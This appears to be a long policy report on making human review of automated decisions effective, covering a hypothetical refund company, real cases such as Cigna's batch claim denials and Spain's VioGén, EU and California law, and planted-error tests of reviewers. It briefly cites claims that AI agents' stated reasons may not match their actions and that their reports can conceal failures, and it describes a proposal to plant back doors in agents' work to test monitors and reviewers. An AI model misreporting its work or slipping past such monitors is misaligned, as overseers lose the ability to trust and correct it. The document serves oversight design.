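| Reason for the trigger | The refund is above 1,000 euros | Intervention rule |
| Alternatives | Refuse, pay part or ask for evidence, with the effect of each | Intervention rule |
| The system's reasons | "The customer returned the laptop within the time limit" | AI system |

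The officer can detect the fraud from the two serial numbers, but would be misled by the system's reasons. If the warehouse has not recorded a serial number, the screen should mark it as missing.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an escalation message contain the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasons for thinking the action is permissible. This is a useful minimum, but a reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. They argue that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

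Showing the reviewer raw technical detail isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but doesn't show what the code in that file will change.

A reviewer may also need to see earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens in a study of 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. The first is a conventional approval request, and the second adds the details of the action. The third also shows the policy and a chronological log of earlier actions. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but links them to show their combined consequence. If a laptop refund were split in two, the first screen might show the second half as a harmless-looking payment of 700 euros. The fourth would show that this payment brings the total to 1,400 euros and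 crosses the limit.

A clearer interface may not improve decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. Their new interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

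Simple explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of a machine-learning system. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS also warns that too much information can overload reviewers, and that even the colours on a screen can encourage hasty acceptance. The refund company should therefore judge a new screen by how many errors officers catch with it, not by how fast they work or how much they like it.

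### Making a refusal safe for the reviewer

A reviewer may have the power to refuse and still not dare to use it. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later turns out to be right. Let $A$ be the trouble an officer expects for approving a bad claim, and $R$ the trouble for refusing a good one. An officer who wants to avoid trouble will refuse only if the chance that the claim is bad is greater than

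$$\frac{R}{A + R}$$

If a wrongful refusal brings the officer nine times as much trouble as a wrongful approval, the officer will refuse only when at least 90% sure that refusal is right. If the company punishes only wrongful approvals, the officer will refuse almost everything. The company should set these consequences in proportion to the harm each mistake does.

Targets can have the same effect as blame. In Robodebt, an Australian programme for recovering welfare payments, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many did not review the notices properly. A refunds officer with a target of 15 cases an hour has 4 minutes for each, and one call to the warehouse would put the officer behind. The company should exclude cases that need further enquiries from any speed target.

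Officers may also put the company's interests first without being told to. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. At the refund company, officers might leave wrongful refusals in place because they save money. The rule should say that correcting these refusals is part of the officer's job.

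Reviewers may also be unable to disagree with the system because they lack expertise. An officer who cannot tell whether a laptop was damaged before or after the sale will tend to accept the system's conclusion. The rule should name a technician the officer can ask, and keep the money on hold until the technician answers.

The refund company could protect refusals by adding these terms to its rule:

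- Approving and refusing take the same number of steps, and neither button is preselected.
- A refusal made in good faith on the available evidence does not count against the officer, even if the system was right.
- A manager who reverses a refusal must record a name and a reason, and cannot ask the officer to change the original entry.
- An officer who suspects a wider fault can use the rule's power to suspend refunds without asking first, and only the head of customer operations can restart them.

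If the officer's suspension is a mistake, honest customers will have to wait for their money. The company can limit the delay by requiring the head of customer operations to review each suspension within an hour.

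## Sign-offs that change nothing, and what the law counts as human involvement

A reviewer's signature can satisfy a rule even if the reviewer has no influence on the decision. This happened at a large American health insurer and, to a lesser extent, in Polish job centres and Spanish police stations. In each, a person had to confirm the software's proposal and almost always did.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

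In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer has to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgement. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, whose health plans cover 18 million people, used an algorithm to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

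Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the 4 minutes a refunds officer takes per claim, the same work would have needed 20,000 hours. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases.

The savings depended on skipping individual review. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with checks by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. At about $135 per claim, refusing them after a proper review would probably have lost money. Batch signatures removed the protection that the cost of review had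 given patients with small claims. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said it reviews claims after treatment, so the reviews do not deprive anyone of care. Two members later sued Cigna in California. According to The Hospitalist, they accuse it of failing to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. ProPublica could not determine how many claims the system approved before any reached a doctor, but 1.2 seconds is too short to review a claim, whatever the outcome.

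### Job seekers in Poland

Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and counsellors could override it. About a third of the unemployed were put in the lowest category, which shut them out of most training and job programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half of the counsellors had used the power at least once.

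Counsellors had to type a justification only when they disagreed with the algorithm. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. Each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

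The low figure doesn't mean counsellors trusted the tool. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called it useless for their daily work. Some influenced the result without openly changing it. The form offered no way to record homelessness as an obstacle to work, for example, so counsellors picked the nearest answer, such as "health restrictions". One described making sure homeless people ended up in the lowest category whatever their score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, count such workarounds among the reasons staff who disliked the algorithm rarely overrode it. An override rate can therefore understate how much people influence decisions. But a hidden workaround leaves the job seeker with no stated reasons to dispute, and nobody else can check it.

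Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government stopped using the system a year later. The ruling concerned how the law authorised the use of personal data, not the quality of the counsellors' oversight.

### Risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. This rule makes sense if the worst mistake is to protect someone too little, but it prevents officers from correcting a score that is too high.

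Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both report that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The figure dates from 2014, so it describes an older version of the form than the one police adopted in 2019. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload rises, and it found no clear answer to who is responsible for the level of protection a woman gets. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

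An override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate, because every error that a reviewer corrects is also an override. If reviewers change a share $o$ of all outputs and a share $e$ of the outputs is wrong, the catch rate $c$ satisfies

$$c \le \frac{o}{e}$$

If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, counsellors openly corrected at most 5.8% of the wrong ones. If one VioGén score in ten was too low, officers corrected at most half of those, but if only one in twenty was too low, they could have corrected them all. The 95% figure shows that officers relied heavily on the software, but without an independent estimate of the error rate, it does not prove that their review failed.

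### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act regulates oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

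- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

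Most of these provisions describe what overseers must be able to do. Apart from the duty to suspend and the two-person check on biometric matches, they rarely specify when a person has to act. Suppose a recruiter can reverse any ranking of job applicants but has never done so. The employer could cite the recruiter's training and authority as evidence of compliance. A regulator could reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, but the Act gives no catch rate, confidence threshold or maximum caseload that would settle the argument. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is also weak protection, because wrong advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically.

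Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, also find that the Act places detailed obligations on providers but gives limited guidance on how to meet them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in an organisation's governance. An intervention rule can fill part of this gap by requiring overseers to examine particular cases, rather than only giving them a general power to intervene.

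These duties do not yet apply. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the amending regulation of July 2026 sets them to take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market before the 2027 date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030. An unmodified recruitment system sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these requirements for years.

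Some systems may not come under them. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a points formula like Poland's might not count as AI. The refund company's system is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention retail refunds.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

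The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to give companies a reason to add a human signature. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the European data protection authorities, who say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". Under their guidelines, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The consultation notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

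In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of SCHUFA's information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

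The judgment matters for any organisation that buys scores. Suppose the refund company pays a supplier for fraud scores, and its officers refuse nearly every claim that has a high score. If the refusals affect customers seriously enough, the supplier may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an officer confirms each refusal. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so it is unclear how often officers would have to depart from the score. Going against the score on a few claims chosen at random to raise that rate would harm customers without making the review more meaningful.

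The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This proposal was separate from the amendments to the AI Act. A company that wants to use the exception should check the current text.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test into its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person's decision if a business uses its output without "human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information,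 and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules came too late for Cigna's batch refusals of 2022 and never applied in Poland or Spain, but their conditions show where each arrangement was weak:

| Condition | Cigna's doctors | Polish counsellors | Spanish officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know how to interpret the output | Probably, since it was a simple mismatch | Doubtful, because the ministry kept the scoring secret | Doubtful, because the exact formula is secret |
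| Analyse it with other relevant information | No, according to former employees | Little time to do so | Possible, since they question the woman themselves |
| Have authority to change the decision | On paper | Yes, with a written reason | Only upwards |

The definition is stricter than a requirement to keep a person in the loop, because a reviewer's authority alone does not satisfy it. However, it covers only the review process, not the results, so reviewers could meet it and still catch few errors.

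Businesses also have a reason to interpret the test generously, because the rules on automated decisions do not apply if their reviewers meet it. Otherwise, a business has to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### The draft European standard

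A technical standard may eventually give companies more detail on what Article 14 requires. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight, among other subjects, and the current draft is called prEN 18229-3. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency and human oversight in any sector. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In March 2026, while the text was still a draft, the institute approved a project to adopt it.

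The standard will gain legal force only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says it first checks whether a finished standard reflects the law. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding requirements, and they must prove otherwise if they disagree. CEN and CENELEC expected to publish the first AI standards in 2026. According to Orrick, problems with standards helped delay the high-risk rules.

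If the final text only requires providers to supply an override button and a training manual, it will repeat the weakness of Article 14. A company that followed the text would also gain a legal presumption in its favour. The text would be more useful if it required providers to measure how often overseers catch errors under realistic workloads.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requirements like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. His first objection is that all of them depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

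His second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt. An agency can answer critics by saying an official makes the final decision, without showing that the algorithm is accurate or suitable for the task. When the system causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the official, who had little control over it, rather than on the managers and suppliers who chose and built it.

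The cases support much of this. Internal documents show that Poland's ministry adjusted its formula so that about 60% of the unemployed would fall into the middle category and 20% into each of the others. Counsellors could move individuals between categories, but they could not correct a formula designed to produce fixed proportions rather than measure need. In Spain, Eticas reports that the designers of an earlier version of VioGén set its risk thresholds partly according to the resources available for protection. An officer who raises one woman's score does not change that policy. Cigna's refusal letters carried the names of individual doctors, although other people had designed the system that produced the refusals.

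Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its reviewers would catch errors, it could not rely on them as a safeguard.

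Human review can give individuals a way to correct a mistake, even if it does not make the system accurate. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for Nick van Terheyden, who is himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal, but an outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. This took seven months from the date of the test, and few patients go that far. Suppose 100 of the refund company's 300 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and 5% of those customers ask for a recheck. Five cases reach an officer, who corrects three of them at a catch rate of 60%, and the other 97 refusals stand. Rechecks on request help people who complain, but they cannot replace checks that the company starts itself.

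Oversight can also make someone answerable for a decision. A named reviewer can explain why a claim failed and hear evidence that the software never received. This is a good reason to keep a person involved even where the software is more accurate. But it works only if the reviewer has real authority, and having a reviewer does not excuse the people who set the caseload or chose the system. So the refund company's rule should name who is responsible for the system's error rate as well as who decides each claim.

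The most direct challenge to Green is that poor oversight often has causes an organisation can change. *How Context Matters*, which also studies the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape what frontline staff do. The Polish ministry could have reduced counsellors' caseloads, or required no more writing to change a profile than to confirm it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including colleagues who question each other's judgements and developers who work with the staff using a system. She warns that AI can weaken these relationships, because a convincing answer gives people less reason to consult a colleague. Her argument suggests useful changes, but it is theoretical, and she does not report how many more errors reviewers would catch.

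These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot do the job, since the share of errors reviewers catch varies widely with the task and conditions. But they do not address his point about flaws in the system, which reviewers cannot repair one case at a time. His remedy could also delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it assists, because the approval process could be long. Officials working without such a tool can be arbitrary too, which was one of the Polish government's reasons for introducing profiling.

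Green wrote about governments. A private company does not need to win a public vote before it automates refunds, but it can still adopt his burden of proof. Before the system goes into service, the head of customer operations could present its error rate, the expected caseload and the officers' catch rate to someone whose budget does not benefit from the automation. The company would first have to measure the catch rate, now assumed to be 60%, which it can do by planting errors in the officers' queue.

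## Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers' catch rate is to put decisions the company knows are wrong into their queue and count how many they stop. Reviewers' own estimates are no substitute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident, but they missed defects that gave no outward sign because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

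Anthropic's test of permission prompts used a planted error, but only one per tester. Airports plant them every day.

### Threat images at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives. Threat image projection tests them by adding a stored picture of a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

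1. The software adds a threat to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The software tells the screener at once whether it had added a threat, and it records each added threat as detected or missed.
4. After detecting one, the screener examines the same bag again without the added image. If the software had added nothing, staff inspect the bag.

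Airports use the method both to measure screeners and to keep them alert. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, which makes them easy to miss. The planted threats give screeners more to find and feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The EDPS recommends the method as a model for keeping the people who oversee automated decisions attentive.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million added threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the added threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure a real skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the added images. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors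 will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

Detection of the added threats improved over the four years. Feedback may have helped, but so may training, staff selection or familiarity with the images, and the data cannot separate these causes. Feedback can also mislead a screener who sees threats only as added images. When the software reports that it added nothing to a suspicious bag, the screener may assume the bag is safe. For the same reason, a refunds officer who learns that a doubtful claim is not a test still has to finish checking it.

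### Designing the test

Suppose the refund company wants to test the officers who review its 500 escalated cases each day. Over five working weeks, it adds 50 wrong decisions and 100 correct ones to their queue, or about two wrong and four correct a day. Test cases then make up just over 1% of the queue.

The planted errors should be based on past failures, with new names, dates and amounts. The company's file already contains a laptop return with the wrong serial number and a refund sent to a thief's account. Half of the planted errors should be wrongful refusals, which officers may be slower to correct than wrongful payments. Each case needs a complete order and delivery record, or officers will realize it is planted as soon as they look something up.

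The person who prepares a test case can also get its answer wrong. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's crime laboratory secretly adds invented cases to its analysts' work. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. At the refund company, two people should separately check the expected answer to each test case.

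The share of wrong decisions among the test cases should be close to the 30% in the ordinary queue. If errors suddenly became much more common, officers would look harder, and the test would overstate how well they normally catch errors. Among large refunds with high confidence scores, perhaps one decision in 100 is wrong, so the company has to plant errors there very sparingly and the test takes longer.

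Officers should know that tests take place but not when. They should have their normal caseload and time per case, and the tests should include busy days and the ends of shifts. Six extra cases take about 25 minutes a day, which the company should add to the officers' hours.

The correct decisions show how often officers wrongly overturn one. Requests for more evidence need a separate count. A request counts as a catch if it would have exposed a planted error, but on a correct decision it counts as a delay, not a rejection.

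A planted error must have no effect even if the officer approves it. The company can give each test case a hidden mark and have the payment software block every marked refund. It should try this block on a marked one-euro refund to its own account before the test begins. It should also use the mark to keep test cases out of the accounts, the error charts and any data used to train the system.

A planted error can also involve people outside the queue. An officer may write to the invented customer or call the warehouse, so someone has to supply believable answers. If an officer suspects a wider fraud and suspends all refunds, a coordinator must be able to reveal the test immediately. The Houston laboratory similarly kept its invented DNA profiles out of the national database, and it told police officers when it had used their names so that a call from an analyst would not expose the test.

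### Ability and readiness to object

A catch rate can mislead on its own, because an officer who overturns every decision catches every error. The ability measure $d'$ from signal detection theory, described earlier, takes both kinds of mistake into account. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to oversight. It also provides a second measure, the criterion, which shows how much evidence an officer wants before objecting. With $c$ as the catch rate and $w$ as the share of correct decisions overturned, the two are

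$$d' = z(c) - z(w) \qquad\qquad b = -\frac{z(c) + z(w)}{2}$$

A positive criterion means that the officer is reluctant to object, and a negative one means that the officer objects readily. Three officers might get these results:

| Officer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Ability ($d'$) | Criterion ($b$) | Net gain a day if all officers did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | €18,400 |
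| B | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 | €900 |
| C | 50% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 | €7,300 |

The last column applies each officer's rates to the queue of 500 cases, 150 of them wrong, and counts 200 euros for each wrong outcome. Officers A and B have the same catch rate, but B's work is almost worthless because B overturns so many correct decisions. B and C have the same ability and differ only in how readily they object.

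The officers therefore need different help. The company could ask B to request evidence before overturning a decision, and it could check whether C fears the consequences of a refusal. Neither step would make them better at recognising errors, which probably takes better information or training. Accuracy alone can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people who perform equally well with AI advice may require different amounts of evidence, and that expertise does not protect them from this.

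The airport data could not support this analysis. The software recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained a forbidden bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out, so those rejections were not false alarms. A company that plants only errors will also be unable to tell how many of its reviewers' other rejections were false alarms.

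### How many planted errors are enough

If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. More cases narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 59% to 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

With 50 planted errors, the company can judge the team but not individual officers, because each of the five would see only ten. The first row shows the effect of splitting the result into payments and refusals.

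Buser and colleagues worked out how many planted threats an airport needs to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 threats per screener, depending on the half-year.

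The number rose over time because most screeners were finding nearly all the added threats, so their scores barely differed. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. At two planted errors a day, the refund company would need a year to show each of its five officers 100. It should use the results to improve working conditions and training, not to decide pay or dismissals.

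### Comparing the AI, the officers and the two together

Planted errors show what officers do when the AI is wrong, but not whether the company would do better with the AI alone or the officers alone. For that, it needs an ordinary mix of cases with known answers. It could take 200 past cases from the queue, have one group of officers decide them without seeing the AI's answer, and have a similar group decide them with it. The AI's original decisions provide the third result:

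| Who decides | Right when the AI was wrong (60 cases) | Right when the AI was right (140 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 140 | 140 (70%) |
| Officers alone | 48 | 124 | 172 (86%) |
| Officers with the AI | 36 | 133 | 169 (84.5%) |

Both groups of officers did better than the AI. Their totals are too close to show which group was better, but seeing the AI's answer clearly changed the kinds of mistakes officers made. Those who saw it caught 12 fewer of the AI's errors but made nine fewer mistakes on the cases it had right. If missing an AI error does more harm than overturning a correct decision, the company should hide the AI's answer from its officers.

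Few organisations seem to make this comparison. The EDPS warns against assuming that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone, since the pairing can combine human slowness and bias with a machine's inflexibility. The Joint Research Centre used part of the design in its hiring and lending experiments, showing the system's recommendations to some of the professionals but not to others.

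Planting errors only in the review queue also leaves out errors that would never reach it. The company can plant some errors earlier, before the triggers decide what to escalate. If the triggers escalate half of these errors and officers catch 80% of the escalated ones, together they catch 40% of the planted errors.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an end-to-end test of this kind for companies whose AI agents do AI research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a back door in code, across the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that published the proposal, has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.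 They also suggest planting flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model.

Overseers who watch the whole system instead of single cases need a different test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which some overseers assess applicants while others can stop the AI or report unfairness. One risk is that the software transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately. Planting a single wrong assessment would test the overseers who assess applicants, but testing the others would require simulating a rise in errors for one group of applicants.

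### Setting the pass mark

The company should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because managers can find a reason to accept almost any score afterwards. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance when people test an AI system. The company should document the same details before it tests its reviewers.

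The refund company's calculations assume a catch rate of 60%. Catching 30 of 50 planted errors would match that figure without confirming it, since officers with a true rate of 50% would do at least as well about one time in ten. To be confident that the true rate is above 60%, the company needs 38 catches. If it also wants officers to overturn fewer than 10% of correct decisions, it can accept no more than four mistakes in 100. It might write:

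| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least 38 errors caught and no more than 4 correct decisions overturned | The rule stays in force, and occasional tests continue |
| 30 to 37 errors caught | The company extends the test to 200 planted errors |
| Fewer than 30 errors caught | A second officer checks every "ask first" case until the team passes a new test |
| More than 4 correct decisions overturned | Officers must ask for evidence before they overturn a decision |
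| A second failure to catch enough errors | Staff decide the "ask first" cases without the AI |

A strict pass mark will fail some good teams. Officers who catch 70% of errors on average would reach a pass mark of 38 out of 50 only 22% of the time. With 200 planted errors, the pass mark would be about 135, and the same officers would pass about 80% of the time. This is why a middling score leads to a longer test rather than a penalty.

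If officers fail the test, the company should look for a pattern in the errors they missed. If most came late in the shift, shorter shifts may help. If most were wrongful refusals, the screen may lack the customer's evidence. The company should then repeat the test with new cases. The ICO suggests reporting test results to senior management and having a fallback ready in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence. The company also needs a fallback in case the reviewers' own competence is in doubt.

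### Checklists and experiments

The EU AI Act sets no pass mark for oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the decisions.

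A checklist is easy to use, but an organisation can satisfy every item even if its reviewers catch no errors. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control. Langer and colleagues add that a checklist could grow indefinitely, because auditors could ask about overseers' skills, working hours and many other things.

Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they are expensive and require people trained in psychology or in research on how people use technology. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and a reliable conclusion may take several studies. It is also unclear how often experiments should be repeated, and whether a system update or a change of staff calls for a new one.

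Some requirements are hard to test by either method. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so researchers may disagree about which outputs are wrong. An overseer's understanding of a system's limits is also difficult to measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it afterwards. Small businesses without a compliance department would find this uncertainty hardest to manage.

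They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. Their paper is an argument and reports no trial of either method. For decisions with a clear right answer, planting errors is a practical middle course because it tests reviewers during their ordinary work. An employer that cannot define a fair ranking could still plant clear violations. It might give one recruiter an application under a man's name, give another the same application under a woman's name with a much lower score, and see whether the second recruiter objects.

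### Objections to planting errors

**Cost.** The Houston laboratory aims to make invented cases 5% of its work, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. In 2018, blood samples and other supplies cost nearly $29,000 for toxicology alone. Refund cases are much cheaper to invent. If each of the 150 cases takes 15 minutes to prepare and staff time costs 60 euros an hour, preparing them costs 2,250 euros and reviewing them costs another 600. If the test showed that reviewers catch 20% of errors instead of the assumed 60%, the company would learn that it was losing 12,000 euros a day more than it thought.

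Officers may resent managers who deceive them with planted errors. Telling them about the programme in advance removes much of the deception. Airport screeners, for example, know that the software monitors them. The company should also explain how it will use the results and let officers see and dispute their own. The ICO goes further and suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This could show whether reviewers stand by a correct objection under pressure, but it is more likely than planted errors to damage trust, so the company should agree on it with staff first.

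Reviewers who recognise a test will try harder. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, American crime laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that announced tests may overstate accuracy.

Houston's analysts spotted 51 of 901 completed test cases, or about 6%. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and explaining how they did it, and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses their explanations to make later tests harder to spot.

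Planted errors that look artificial may distort test results only to a limited extent. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images from an airport's threat projection system. In about one image in six, the added threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to find.

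The refund company can let officers report cases they suspect are tests, then leave those cases out of the catch rate. If officers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors and recognise five of those 40 as tests, the catch rate for the rest is 35 out of 45, or 78%.

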